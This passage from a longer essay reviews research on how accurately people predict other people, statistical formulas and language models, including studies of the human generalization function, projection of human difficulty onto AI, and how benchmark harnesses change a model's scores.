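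Participants without instructions in these experiments were probably imagining themselves in the other person's position at least sometimes. The experiments therefore tested only whether more deliberate effort helps, not whether simulation itself is useful.

In the final experiment, people predicted more accurately when they could learn the other person's views by talking to them, but not when they only imagined those views. Part of this gain is unsurprising, since someone who has just heard an opinion hardly needs to predict it. But the result fits Fodor's advice to ask him where he will be on Thursday, and it means that tests forbidding questions remove people's most reliable method.

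### People against formulas

Some studies have compared people's predictions of others with those of statistical formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing clinicians with simple formulas on questions such as whether a prisoner on parole would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well. William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies of health and human behaviour, and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6 to 16%, with the rest close to a tie.

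One reason formulas can predict people more accurately than experts do is that formulas are consistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to clinicians' own judgments of psychiatric patients, and found that the formula usually diagnosed the patients more accurately than the clinician it imitated. The formula used roughly the clinician's own rule but applied it the same way every time. People's accuracy can vary considerably within a single shift. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning.

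In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three colleagues compared a model with New York judges, who have to predict whether defendants will return to court if released before trial. The researchers trained the model on files from 2008 to 2013, which included charges and criminal records but nothing about how defendants looked or spoke in court. In their simulations, following the model could have cut missed court dates by up to a quarter without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by about 40% without more missed dates. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

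Nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court if released, so the researchers relied on the fact that some judges are stricter than others, although courts assign them similar cases. They looked at defendants whom lenient judges had released and asked which ones the model would have jailed. This method is clever, but it doesn't test the model in real court decisions. Judges may also have been weighing things other than the risk of a missed court date. Still, meeting defendants in person seems to have done little to make up for the model's better use of their files.

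Judges and clinicians mostly deal with strangers, and people may be better at predicting their friends. *Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared people with a computer at predicting which jokes someone would find funny, a task that ought to suit humans. According to *It's No Joke*, a blog post quoting an article in *Forbes*, the study used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends. The computer was right 61% of the time and the people about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

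A recommender of this kind finds patterns in many people's ratings, such as that those who like one joke tend to dislike another, and applies them to the person in question without any theory of humour. It was only slightly more accurate than humans and, more surprisingly, a long friendship did little to improve people's predictions. People were still reluctant to rely on the recommender, which Yeomans and colleagues attribute partly to the belief that it is easier to understand how a human picks a joke.

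Formulas also have limited accuracy. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported on a competition in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's first nine years to predict their lives at fifteen. The best entry explained only about a fifth of the variation in school grades, and was barely better than a simple formula with four variables. Some of what people fail to predict about each other may therefore be unpredictable with any available method.

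### Language models against human forecasters

Until recently, people had a clear advantage over formulas on new questions. A bail model needs thousands of past bail cases, while a person can guess how voters will react to a new message. Language models can now make such guesses too.

Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature* (2026) led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. Her team collected 70 survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants in the United States. In a typical experiment, one group reads a message, another doesn't, and both answer the same question. The researchers gave GPT-4, a language model from 2023, descriptions of imaginary respondents and asked how each would answer. They used the difference between the groups' simulated answers as the predicted effect of the message.

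*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that in an earlier version of the study, which attracted attention in 2024, GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished experiments, which the model could not have read about, and GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters. But Bickley notes that it consistently overestimated effects, by a factor of about two. If it predicts that a message will win over six voters in a hundred, three is a better estimate. He also reports that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, so the people must have got some things right that the model got wrong.

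People's beliefs about one another contain a good deal of accurate information, even when no individual has all of it. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts from 119 experts and two language models for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. The experts' pooled forecasts correlated with the results at 0.87, almost as high as GPT-4's 0.89 and far above the 0.07 of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Pooling cancels out many individual mistakes, so a typical expert would have done worse alone.

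More recent models also make useful forecasts of experiments outside surveys. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models researchers' plans for economic experiments whose results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model she tested, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from each other). On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be an error of 0.8 points. Guessing the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 standard deviations. The gap in points is small because most of the effects were small. The models' forecast ranges also contained the true result about as often as they should. Vivalt did not put the same questions to people, so her result doesn't show how far ahead of people the models are.

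Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, come closer to a direct comparison. They used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate a behavior is in a given place, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each of 555 combinations of behavior and place. Its estimates were closer to the average than any participant's own ratings were. Three later models beat between 96% and 98.7% of the participants.

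The comparison was less fair than it sounds, because the participants gave their own opinions while the models had to guess the average. Strimling and colleagues reply that such ratings largely reflect what one's society accepts, which seems partly right. But someone who hates whistling may know that most people don't mind it, and the comparison still counts their rating as an error. The models also made some odd mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 9, GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, while people gave it an average of 7.7.

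Nearly all these tests concern averages, and language models are worse at predicting how people differ. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* notes that GPT-4 was poor at predicting how an effect would vary by gender or ethnicity, and that its predictions correlated only weakly with the results of field experiments. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which GPT-4 stood in for the participants of 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, though predictions were less accurate for those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

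A manager usually wants to predict one colleague rather than the average employee. Models can also predict individuals to some extent if they have enough information about them. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and had a language model answer a survey as each of them. The model matched participants' answers about 85% as well as participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. The study did not test how well participants' friends could predict their answers.

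### The inversion problem

Kleinberg et al. imagine a smart pantry that predicts what its owner will eat, not what she wants to eat. She has trouble resisting Doritos, so she keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that she finishes every bag, so it orders larger bags, and then more of them. She finishes those too, which confirms the pantry's predictions, and she ends up eating far more than she wants to.

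Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem. The designer wants to know a mental state, such as a preference, but the data contain only behaviour, so the mental state has to be inferred. They compare this to sonar, which measures only how long a sound takes to come back. Sound travels through seawater at roughly 1,500 metres a second, so an echo that returns after two seconds comes from an object about 1,500 metres away. Without knowing the physics, a commander could not work out the distance to anything, however many echoes he collected.

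The pantry's record of empty bags likewise may not show whether its owner enjoys having plenty of crisps around or wishes they weren't there. Suppose the two are equally likely, and she finishes an open bag 95% of the time in either case. Even after a hundred empty bags, the probability of each is still 0.5. Now suppose the record also shows that she used to buy small bags, although they cost more per gram. If 60% of people who are fighting temptation do this, but only 10% of those who aren't, the odds are 6 to 1 that she is fighting it, a probability of about 0.86. That inference requires some knowledge of temptation, which a friend has from experience but a designer would have to build into the pantry.

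Kleinberg et al. offer evidence of the problem from Facebook, which uses one algorithm to suggest new friends and another to rank friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. An audit in the United States found that the ranking algorithm placed posts by friends of another race lower, even after accounting for users' interest in the content. Yet users valued posts from both groups of friends equally when researchers asked what they wanted to see. The algorithm that suggests friends did not show the same bias. The two probably differ because people choose friends deliberately but scroll through posts almost automatically, and the ranking algorithm had learned from the scrolling.

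The users may have given the answer they thought they should give, in which case their scrolling was better evidence of their preferences. The paper's preprint defines preferences as what people would choose if they deliberated more, and Kleinberg et al. concede there that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Their argument still holds, because anyone who believes the scrolling over the survey is relying on a view about how minds produce behaviour, and that view did not come from the record of clicks.

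### What people can do with little information

Economists often illustrate human prediction with an experiment that Thomas Schelling described in 1960. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place or time and couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They had no record of the other person's behaviour, and probably no experience of the situation. They succeeded because each did what the other would expect, whereas a defendant or a patient has no particular reason to do what a formula predicts.

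People can also learn something about a stranger from a very brief look. In 1993, Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal found that people's ratings of university teachers, based on half a minute of silent video of each, correlated at 0.76 with the teachers' end-of-term ratings from their students. The study had only 13 teachers, so the exact figure is unreliable. By contrast, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a language model further on 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 people to improve its predictions of new experiments. This comparison slightly favors humans, because the viewers had spent their whole lives watching people before they saw the video.

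Meehl, a leading advocate of formulas, gave an example of where they fail. A formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who hears that he broke his leg this morning would expect him to stay home. A language model would also get this right if told about the leg. Meehl thought, however, that clinicians overruled formulas far too often, for reasons that turned out not to matter. Knowing about a person's situation therefore gives people an advantage over formulas only if they can tell when the situation is unusual enough to change the prediction.

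In conversation, people predict each other within fractions of a second. In 2009, Tanya Stivers and colleagues measured the gap between questions and answers in ten languages and found that it was typically about a fifth of a second. Preparing even a single word takes about three times as long, so listeners must start planning a reply before the speaker has finished. To do that, they must predict roughly what she is about to say and when she will stop.

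People often predict one another wrongly, but their mistakes rarely last. Mark Dingemanse and colleagues studied informal conversations in twelve languages in 2015 and found that someone asked for clarification, with a question such as "Huh?" or "Who?", about every 90 seconds. This helps explain how couples who score 35% on Ickes's test manage to run a household. A husband can tell his wife that he is worried about money, and he can correct her if she guesses wrong. Language models can also ask and answer questions, so this ability distinguishes people from a bail formula more than from a chatbot.

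People predict each other well enough to cooperate, even with little information and in new situations, as long as they have much in common and can check their guesses. They are poor at guessing unspoken thoughts, and statistical methods usually match or beat them when there are good records of similar cases. To compare people with machines fairly, we should therefore look at whether a manager's first guesses about a machine are worse than his first guesses about a colleague, and how soon he would find out that his guesses were wrong. We shouldn't assume that he reads his colleague accurately.

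## Do people predict machines worse than they predict people?

A manager who has watched a new colleague do one job well has some idea which other jobs to give her. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies what happens when people reason about language models in the same way. Unlike the 2015 essay about the loan model, which Mullainathan also co-wrote, this paper reports data the researchers collected.

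### The human generalization function

Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for how people generalize from a model's answer to one question to its performance on another. After a person sees the first answer, the function gives the probability she assigns to the model answering the second question correctly. If she sees a correct answer about college physics, she may become surer that the model can do school arithmetic, but she will probably learn nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

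The researchers measured the function with an online survey. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. Respondents knew that a language model had given the answer, but not which one. The survey collected 18,972 judgments on 79 tasks. Fifty-seven were school and professional subjects from a standard test called MMLU, and 22 were puzzles that other researchers had selected because models did poorly on them.

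Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would, and used more of those in later rounds. People generalise in a fairly regular way. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, BERT told them apart about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only on whether the first answer was correct.

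People tend to react more to mistakes than to successes. BERT estimated a 46% chance that respondents would revise their view after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. A wrong answer to an easy question also made them doubt the model on hard questions, while a right one hardly changed what they expected. Doubting a person for the same reason is sensible, since an accountant who can't add is unlikely to be good at tax law.

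Judging from one correct answer what else someone can do works less well with models than with people. Respondents who saw a correct answer to an economics question about income and saving became more confident that the model could work out a short sum with negative numbers and brackets. Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, got the economics question right and the sum wrong. It also kept track of three football players as they swapped positions, but failed on another problem with almost the same wording.

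### Why a better model can do worse in use

A conventional test fixes the questions in advance. A model's score is the sum of p(x) × t(x) over all questions, where p(x) is question x's share of the test and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. Outside a test, people choose which questions to give a model, partly based on what they think of it. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x | f), which is question x's share of the questions people give to model f. A change to the model can then affect its score by changing which answers are right or what people ask.

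They illustrate this with two models. Suppose there are 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, which students normally learn last. Model A can answer only the arithmetic. Its user realises this, gives it only arithmetic, and gets 100% correct answers. Model B can answer the arithmetic and the multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus. Its user sees it solve some hard problems, concludes that it is good at mathematics, and gives it all 300 questions, of which it gets 200 (67%) right. On a fixed test of all 300 questions, B would have beaten A by 67% to 33%, because it can answer every question A can and the multivariable calculus as well.

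Whether B is worse for its user depends on how much harm wrong answers do. B gives her 100 more right answers than A, but also 100 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful. If it does more harm, she is better off using A and doing the calculus herself.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that people can end up worse off with the better of almost any two models, where the better model is right on every question the other gets right. This happens if people give the better model a question it gets wrong and the worse model one it gets right. Real users don't choose questions that badly, so the proof doesn't show how often a better model leaves them worse off.

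He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about users who overestimate how close an AI system's choices are to human ones. Suppose the best choice varies from case to case with a variance of 1, and a user's loss is the square of her error. If she chooses without studying the case, she loses 1 on average. An AI system is always off by 2.1, but she believes it is off by only half that, 1.05. She expects to lose about 1.10 by using it, so she doesn't use it. The developer then reduces the system's error to 1.9. She now expects to lose about 0.90, and will let the system decide whenever she would rather accept that loss than study the case. Each time she does, she loses 1.9², or 3.61.

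### GPT-4 and the cost of mistakes

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight language models by how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. If a wrong answer harms a user α times as much as a right answer helps her, she should give the model a question when she thinks its chance of answering correctly is at least α / (1 + α). That threshold is 50% if the harm equals the benefit, and 99% if the harm is 99 times the benefit. The researchers' score weights the questions a model gets wrong by the same factor, α.

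At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best. It scored 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the others scored between 0.466 and 0.528. It also led at 90%. At 99% it came last with 0.379, but the others scored only between 0.381 and 0.392. The researchers sampled only 500 pairs of questions, so the 0.002 gap between last and second to last could easily be chance.

At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted that a model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people gave it roughly a 62% chance of getting those questions right. Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored best at this threshold, but people still gave it about a 61% chance on the questions it got wrong. People were therefore much too confident in both models on these questions, which matters more than the small difference between the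 two.

The comparison also relies partly on BERT's estimates of what respondents would have believed. Respondents didn't know which model they were judging, so only the one answer they saw could lead them to expect less of Alpaca than of GPT-4. Real users usually know which model they are using. The result is a reasonable warning that a more capable model can mislead people more, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

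### People and models compared directly

The main survey asked only about language models, so it can't show whether people predict other people better. Vafa and colleagues report a test of this in an appendix, using high-school chemistry questions and puzzles about the order of three objects. They collected 300 answers from 15 people, along with answers from language models. Respondents saw one answer and estimated the chance that the same person or model would get another question right. They knew that some answers came from people and others from AI systems, but not which.

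The researchers sorted 585 pairs of questions by whether respondents had put the chance of a right answer below 30%, between 30% and 70%, or above 70%. Respondents were better calibrated about people than about models. When they expected a wrong answer, people were wrong more often than models were, and when they expected a right answer, people were right more often. The more confident respondents were in a person, the more often that person was right, but the pattern was less clear for models.

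Others have repeated this finding more widely than such a small test justifies. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), a news article about the research, reports that participants predicted people quite well and models much worse, without mentioning that only 15 people supplied the human answers. He and colleagues also cite the comparison without giving its size. If the 585 pairs were split evenly between people and models and among the three levels of confidence, each figure would rest on about 100 pairs and be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The true uncertainty is larger because the answers aren't independent. For example, one person who never learned chemistry would get many questions wrong.

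Respondents didn't know whether a person or a model had answered, so prejudice against machines can't explain the difference. But this also forced them to use the same rule for people and models. The test suggests that people's usual rule fits other people better than it fits models. Someone who knows she is judging a model might adjust her predictions, and do better or worse.

He and colleagues ran a larger comparison using economic choices, which have no single right answer. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine choices involving small sums of money, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on average when acting for a user. In September, 300 other Americans made the same choices and predicted the average choice of other participants. Both groups could earn money by predicting accurately. In the table, four of the nine problems show the pattern.

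| Problem | Predicted for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average | Predicted for people | People's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 32 | 49 | 24 | 20 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 36 | 12 | 33 | 31 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 51% | 10% | 56% | 55% |
| Guess at two thirds of everyone's average guess (0 to 100) | 49 | 24 | 49 | 49 |

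The average prediction was further off for GPT-4o than for people in all nine problems, usually several times further. In the betting problem, participants expected GPT-4o to bet slightly more than people do, but it bet far less. He and colleagues put little weight on the contrast between the two groups because they tested the groups eight months apart and the second group was older. But those differences seem unlikely to explain gaps this large.

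But the comparison also overstates how well people predict each other. If everyone assumed that others would choose as they did, the average prediction about people would be exactly right, even if no one had any insight. The participants did something like this. Someone who gave the stranger 10 tokens more than average predicted about 5.5 more from other people and about 3.5 more from GPT-4o. Predictions about people had a standard deviation of about 20 tokens, so many participants must have been well off the mark. Their errors cancelled out because people were predicting people, whereas the same kind of errors about GPT-4o did not.

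*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a test by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted whether GPT-4 would answer questions correctly, and did only slightly better than chance. Without the same test for human answerers, this result can't show whether machines are harder to predict than people, and it depends heavily on which questions the tester picks. But all three studies found that people predicted the models of 2023 and 2024 badly.

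Ashesh Rambachan, one of Vafa's co-authors, told MIT that people might get better at predicting language models just by using them more. But he and his colleagues found that participants with more experience of AI did not predict GPT-4o more accurately. Ordinary use may teach people little, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe rarely finds out how it would have answered a different question.

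### Why machines fail in unexpected places

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could already play draughts and do well on intelligence tests, but could not see or move about as well as a one-year-old child. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people find them effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to program. Machines have since become good at recognising images, so his examples are partly out of date, but his explanation still supports this conclusion.

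Training also makes language models harder to predict than people. A child learns to add before she learns economics, so anyone who can calculate a rate of saving can almost certainly do simple sums. A language model learns from text in which worked economics problems may be more common than strings of negative numbers in brackets. Its abilities need not build on one another in the order schools teach them, and further training can change them in ways that even its developers don't expect. Dreyfuss and Raux reported in 2024 that people nevertheless tend to assume that what is hard for humans is hard for the model.

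Machines may also use cues that people ignore. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People nearly always called them cats, but standard image classifiers mostly relied on the texture and labeled them elephants. Someone who didn't know this would expect blurred outlines to cause errors, but an animal's unusual coat may cause more.

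If people and machines rely on different cues, they should fail on different images. Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann tested this in 2020 with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong about an image. If a person and a classifier each get 80% of images right and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images, and κ is 0. If they agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Geirhos and his co-authors found that people made errors on many of the same images as other people, and classifiers on many of the same images as other classifiers, but that agreement between people and classifiers was little better than chance. A person's sense of which images are tricky can therefore help predict the errors of one system but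 not those of another that is equally accurate. Geirhos and others reported in 2021 that classifiers trained on much larger collections of images made errors somewhat more like people's, though a substantial gap remained.

A similar gap appears in language models' judgments of arguments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares eight models with people on whether an argument changes their minds. The models' agreement with people (κ) ranged from 0.08 to 0.18 and was highest for GPT-5.5. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. People also differ in what persuades them, which may explain some of the gap.

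In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn compared how people and language models learn concepts from examples. They used the number game, in which a player sees one or more numbers that fit a hidden concept and guesses which others do. Someone who sees 16 might guess powers of two, or just numbers close to 16. People switched flexibly between rules and closeness, and generalised from a single example. Language models relied more on mathematical rules and needed more examples. A person therefore can't assume that a model has drawn the conclusion she would, even if both have seen the same evidence.

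A correct answer is also weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes what Mancoridis and colleagues called "potemkin understanding" in 2025. A model may define a metaphor correctly but fail to recognise one in a text, although anyone who understood the definition could easily do so. Schools can test pupils with a few questions because a pupil who gets those right can usually answer many others. Correct answers to the same questions may show much less about what a model can do.

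Human ideas of difficulty are some help in predicting machine errors, however. Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that questions people find harder were generally harder for language models too. But even the largest models they tested made some mistakes on easy questions, so users had to check answers at every level of difficulty. Newer models also declined fewer questions and more often gave plausible but wrong answers, which people checking them often missed.

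Rewording a question can also change a model's answer unexpectedly. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models' responses to moral scenarios no longer consistently matched people's after the researchers reworded the scenarios. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models handled different phrasings of a question better, but not for every question. People are sensitive to wording too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in an everyday cause-and-effect problem made both people and models much more or less accurate, often on the same problems. Wording makes models harder to predict than people only when a change that seems trivial to a person affects the model's answer, or when a change that seems important does not.

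### One model with two scores

Even developers can be surprised by how much a model's performance depends on the software around it. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, players must work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. A program called a harness sends each situation to the model, returns the model's moves, and determines what the model can keep between steps. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes of its choice. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

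Maximum reasoning did not close the gap between Astra's scores in the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than the 62.7% it scored in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. The run that scored 99.9% was also cheaper than the 62.7% run.

Anyone could predict that a person would also do worse if they had to leave the room after every move and rely on brief notes. Unlike a person's memory, a model's depends on settings that most users never see. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that it had been "puzzled" by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports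 that the model scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3% with two settings changed. The second score is nearly five times the first, although OpenAI's title mentions only a tripling.

Many readers then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as though the models alone accounted for the difference. TNW admits that its own coverage did this. OpenAI's puzzlement is an anecdote and doesn't measure how well developers predict their models. But it shows that it may be impossible to say whether a model can do a task until someone specifies the set-up, which people rarely need to do when predicting a colleague.

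### Similar mistakes on different puzzles

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) found that some machine errors resemble human ones. The study used puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test in the same series. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers compared wrong answers from more than a thousand people with those of two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the latter run at three levels of reasoning effort.

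For each puzzle, the researchers started with a short program that produces the correct answer. Another language model proposed small changes to the program, and the researchers kept any version that reproduced a particular wrong answer. They treated the altered program as a guess at the mistaken rule behind that answer. In one puzzle, every shape should turn blue except the least common one, which should turn red. The most frequent wrong answer made the rightmost shape red instead, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

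This method explained about half of the human errors and between 51 and 63% of the models' errors. Both people and models tended to use rules simpler than the correct one, and these often fitted only some of the examples. The most common mistake in both was picking the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity. This mistake accounted for about 45% of the explained human errors and between 43 and 64% of the models'. A classifier could tell people's errors from the models' to some extent, but not reliably for the two set-ups that were more accurate than people.

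These similarities suggest that machine errors are not always unlike human ones. A person who has seen how people misread such puzzles could probably guess what many of a model's wrong answers would look like. But the unexplained half may contain the stranger errors. Language models also proposed the altered programs and sorted them into types, which may have made the errors look more alike than they are.

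People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. The share of people who solved a puzzle correlated only weakly with a model's success rate on it, at 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' success rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Some of that agreement is to be expected, because three of the four set-ups were the same model at different levels of effort, and chance variation lowers all such correlations. But if the difference is real, a manager who knows how people go wrong could often recognise a model's mistake on seeing it, but would still have trouble guessing which pieces of its work to check.

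## What do people assume about a machine they do not understand?

A manager who can't check all of an unfamiliar model's work needs some idea of where it will fail. Experiments suggest that people usually start from one of two assumptions, though many seem to mix them. Some expect the machine to have trouble with whatever people find hard. Others expect it to make no mistakes or, in a game, always to choose the most rational move.

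### When people treat a machine as human

*On seeing human*, by the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, argues that three factors determine how much people anthropomorphise. The first is knowledge. People know far more about humans than about anything else, so they draw on that knowledge first when they meet something new, especially if it has a face or a voice. They set it aside only if they know something more suitable and make the effort to use it. The second is the wish to predict and control one's surroundings, which makes people look for a mind behind anything that behaves erratically. The third is the wish for company, which makes lonely people more inclined to see a mind in a pet or a gadget.

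The manager knows a lot about loan officers and nothing about neural networks, and his job depends on guessing what the loan model will do. On this account, he is likely to anthropomorphise the model even if he has plenty of social contact.

In 2010 Waytz, Carey Morewedge and four colleagues tested whether unpredictability makes people more likely to attribute a mind to a machine. People whose computers often malfunctioned were more likely to say that the computer had a mind of its own, and people attributed more of a mind to a gadget if the researchers described it as unpredictable. Paying participants to predict a robot correctly also made them anthropomorphise it more. In the last experiment, participants who anthropomorphised something felt that it was more predictable and easier to understand, but the researchers didn't test whether they could predict it better. If the feeling is unfounded,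 people who anthropomorphise a machine because they can't predict it will then overestimate how well they can.

The three factors don't explain which predictions people will make. Someone can call her printer stubborn without expecting it to struggle with long words.

### How projection works

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) developed a testable model of projection in *Human Learning about AI*. They assume that people judge others using what they call the ability model, in which each person has a level of ability, each task has a level of difficulty, and everyone does worse on harder tasks. As tasks get harder, the success rate of weak performers falls faster than that of able ones, so hard tasks separate people more clearly. Success on a hard task is therefore strong evidence of ability, and failure on an easy task is strong evidence against it. Exam boards use similar models to grade pupils.

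Projection comes in when people apply the ability model to an AI system and have to judge how hard each task is for it:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by assuming that a person starts with a guess that the same tasks are hard for AI as for people, and combines it with a vague impression of which tasks are hard for AI. The less the person knows about AI, the vaguer the impression and the closer λ is to 1.

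One mistake can greatly change a forecast. Suppose able people pass 98% of easy items and 70% of hard ones, while weak people pass 60% of easy items and 10% of hard ones. An observer thinks a stranger is equally likely to be able or weak, so she gives him a 40% chance of passing a hard item. Then he fails an easy one. Able people fail easy items 2% of the time and weak people 40% of the time, so the chance that he is able falls from 50% to about 5%. His chance of passing a hard item falls from 40% to about 13% (0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 10%).

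| What the observer saw | Chance that he is able | Chance that he passes a hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 40% |
| Failed an easy item | 5% | 13% |
| Failed a hard item | 25% | 25% |
| Passed an easy item | 62% | 47% |
| Passed a hard item | 88% | 63% |

These forecasts make sense for people. But suppose the observer knows that a machine has an 82% chance of passing any item, however hard people find it. After it fails an easy item, she should still forecast 82% for a hard one, but if she reasons as in the table, she will forecast 13%. If she had learned the 82% from only 100 earlier items, one more failure should lower her forecast to 81% (82 out of 101), whether the failed item was easy or hard.

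### A machine that failed evenly

In 2023 ChatGPT was a machine people did not understand, at least for school mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international test for pupils from fourth grade to high school. They measured how hard each problem was for people by the share of online participants who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, while people solved about two thirds. ChatGPT failed about one problem in five at every level of difficulty, from problems nearly everyone solved to problems hardly anyone did.

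The researchers then asked 911 participants to solve ten of the problems each and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved them. Another 222 participants did the same for a randomly chosen person, and neither group heard about the other. For every ten-point rise in human difficulty, the predicted chance of success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT, although ChatGPT's actual success rate did not fall. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Their average estimate of 80% was almost exactly right. A manager with the same beliefs would expect about the right number of errors from the model, but would look for them mainly in the hardest problems, where they were no more common.

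Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that participants may have thought of ChatGPT as a very good human mathematician, who hardly ever fails an easy problem and sometimes fails a hard one. They found that among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, estimates for other people fell with difficulty about as slowly as the estimates for ChatGPT. The difference in slopes therefore may not mean that people project about half as much onto ChatGPT as onto each other.

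Participants also revised their estimates as the ability model predicts. They first estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, then saw how it had done on a second problem and could change their estimate. A success raised the estimate by about 13 points more if the second problem was one of the hardest for people than if it was one of the easiest. A failure lowered it by only about 5 points more if the second problem was easy than if it was hard. Impressive successes therefore misled people more than silly mistakes did. The ability model may also explain why, in Vafa and colleagues' work on the human generalization function, people generalised from physics to arithmetic but not to literature, since they probably think of physics and arithmetic as related abilities.

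ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and current ones would probably solve nearly all these problems. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people use human difficulty to predict AI performance even when the two are unrelated. They don't claim that the two are always unrelated.

### Does practice help?

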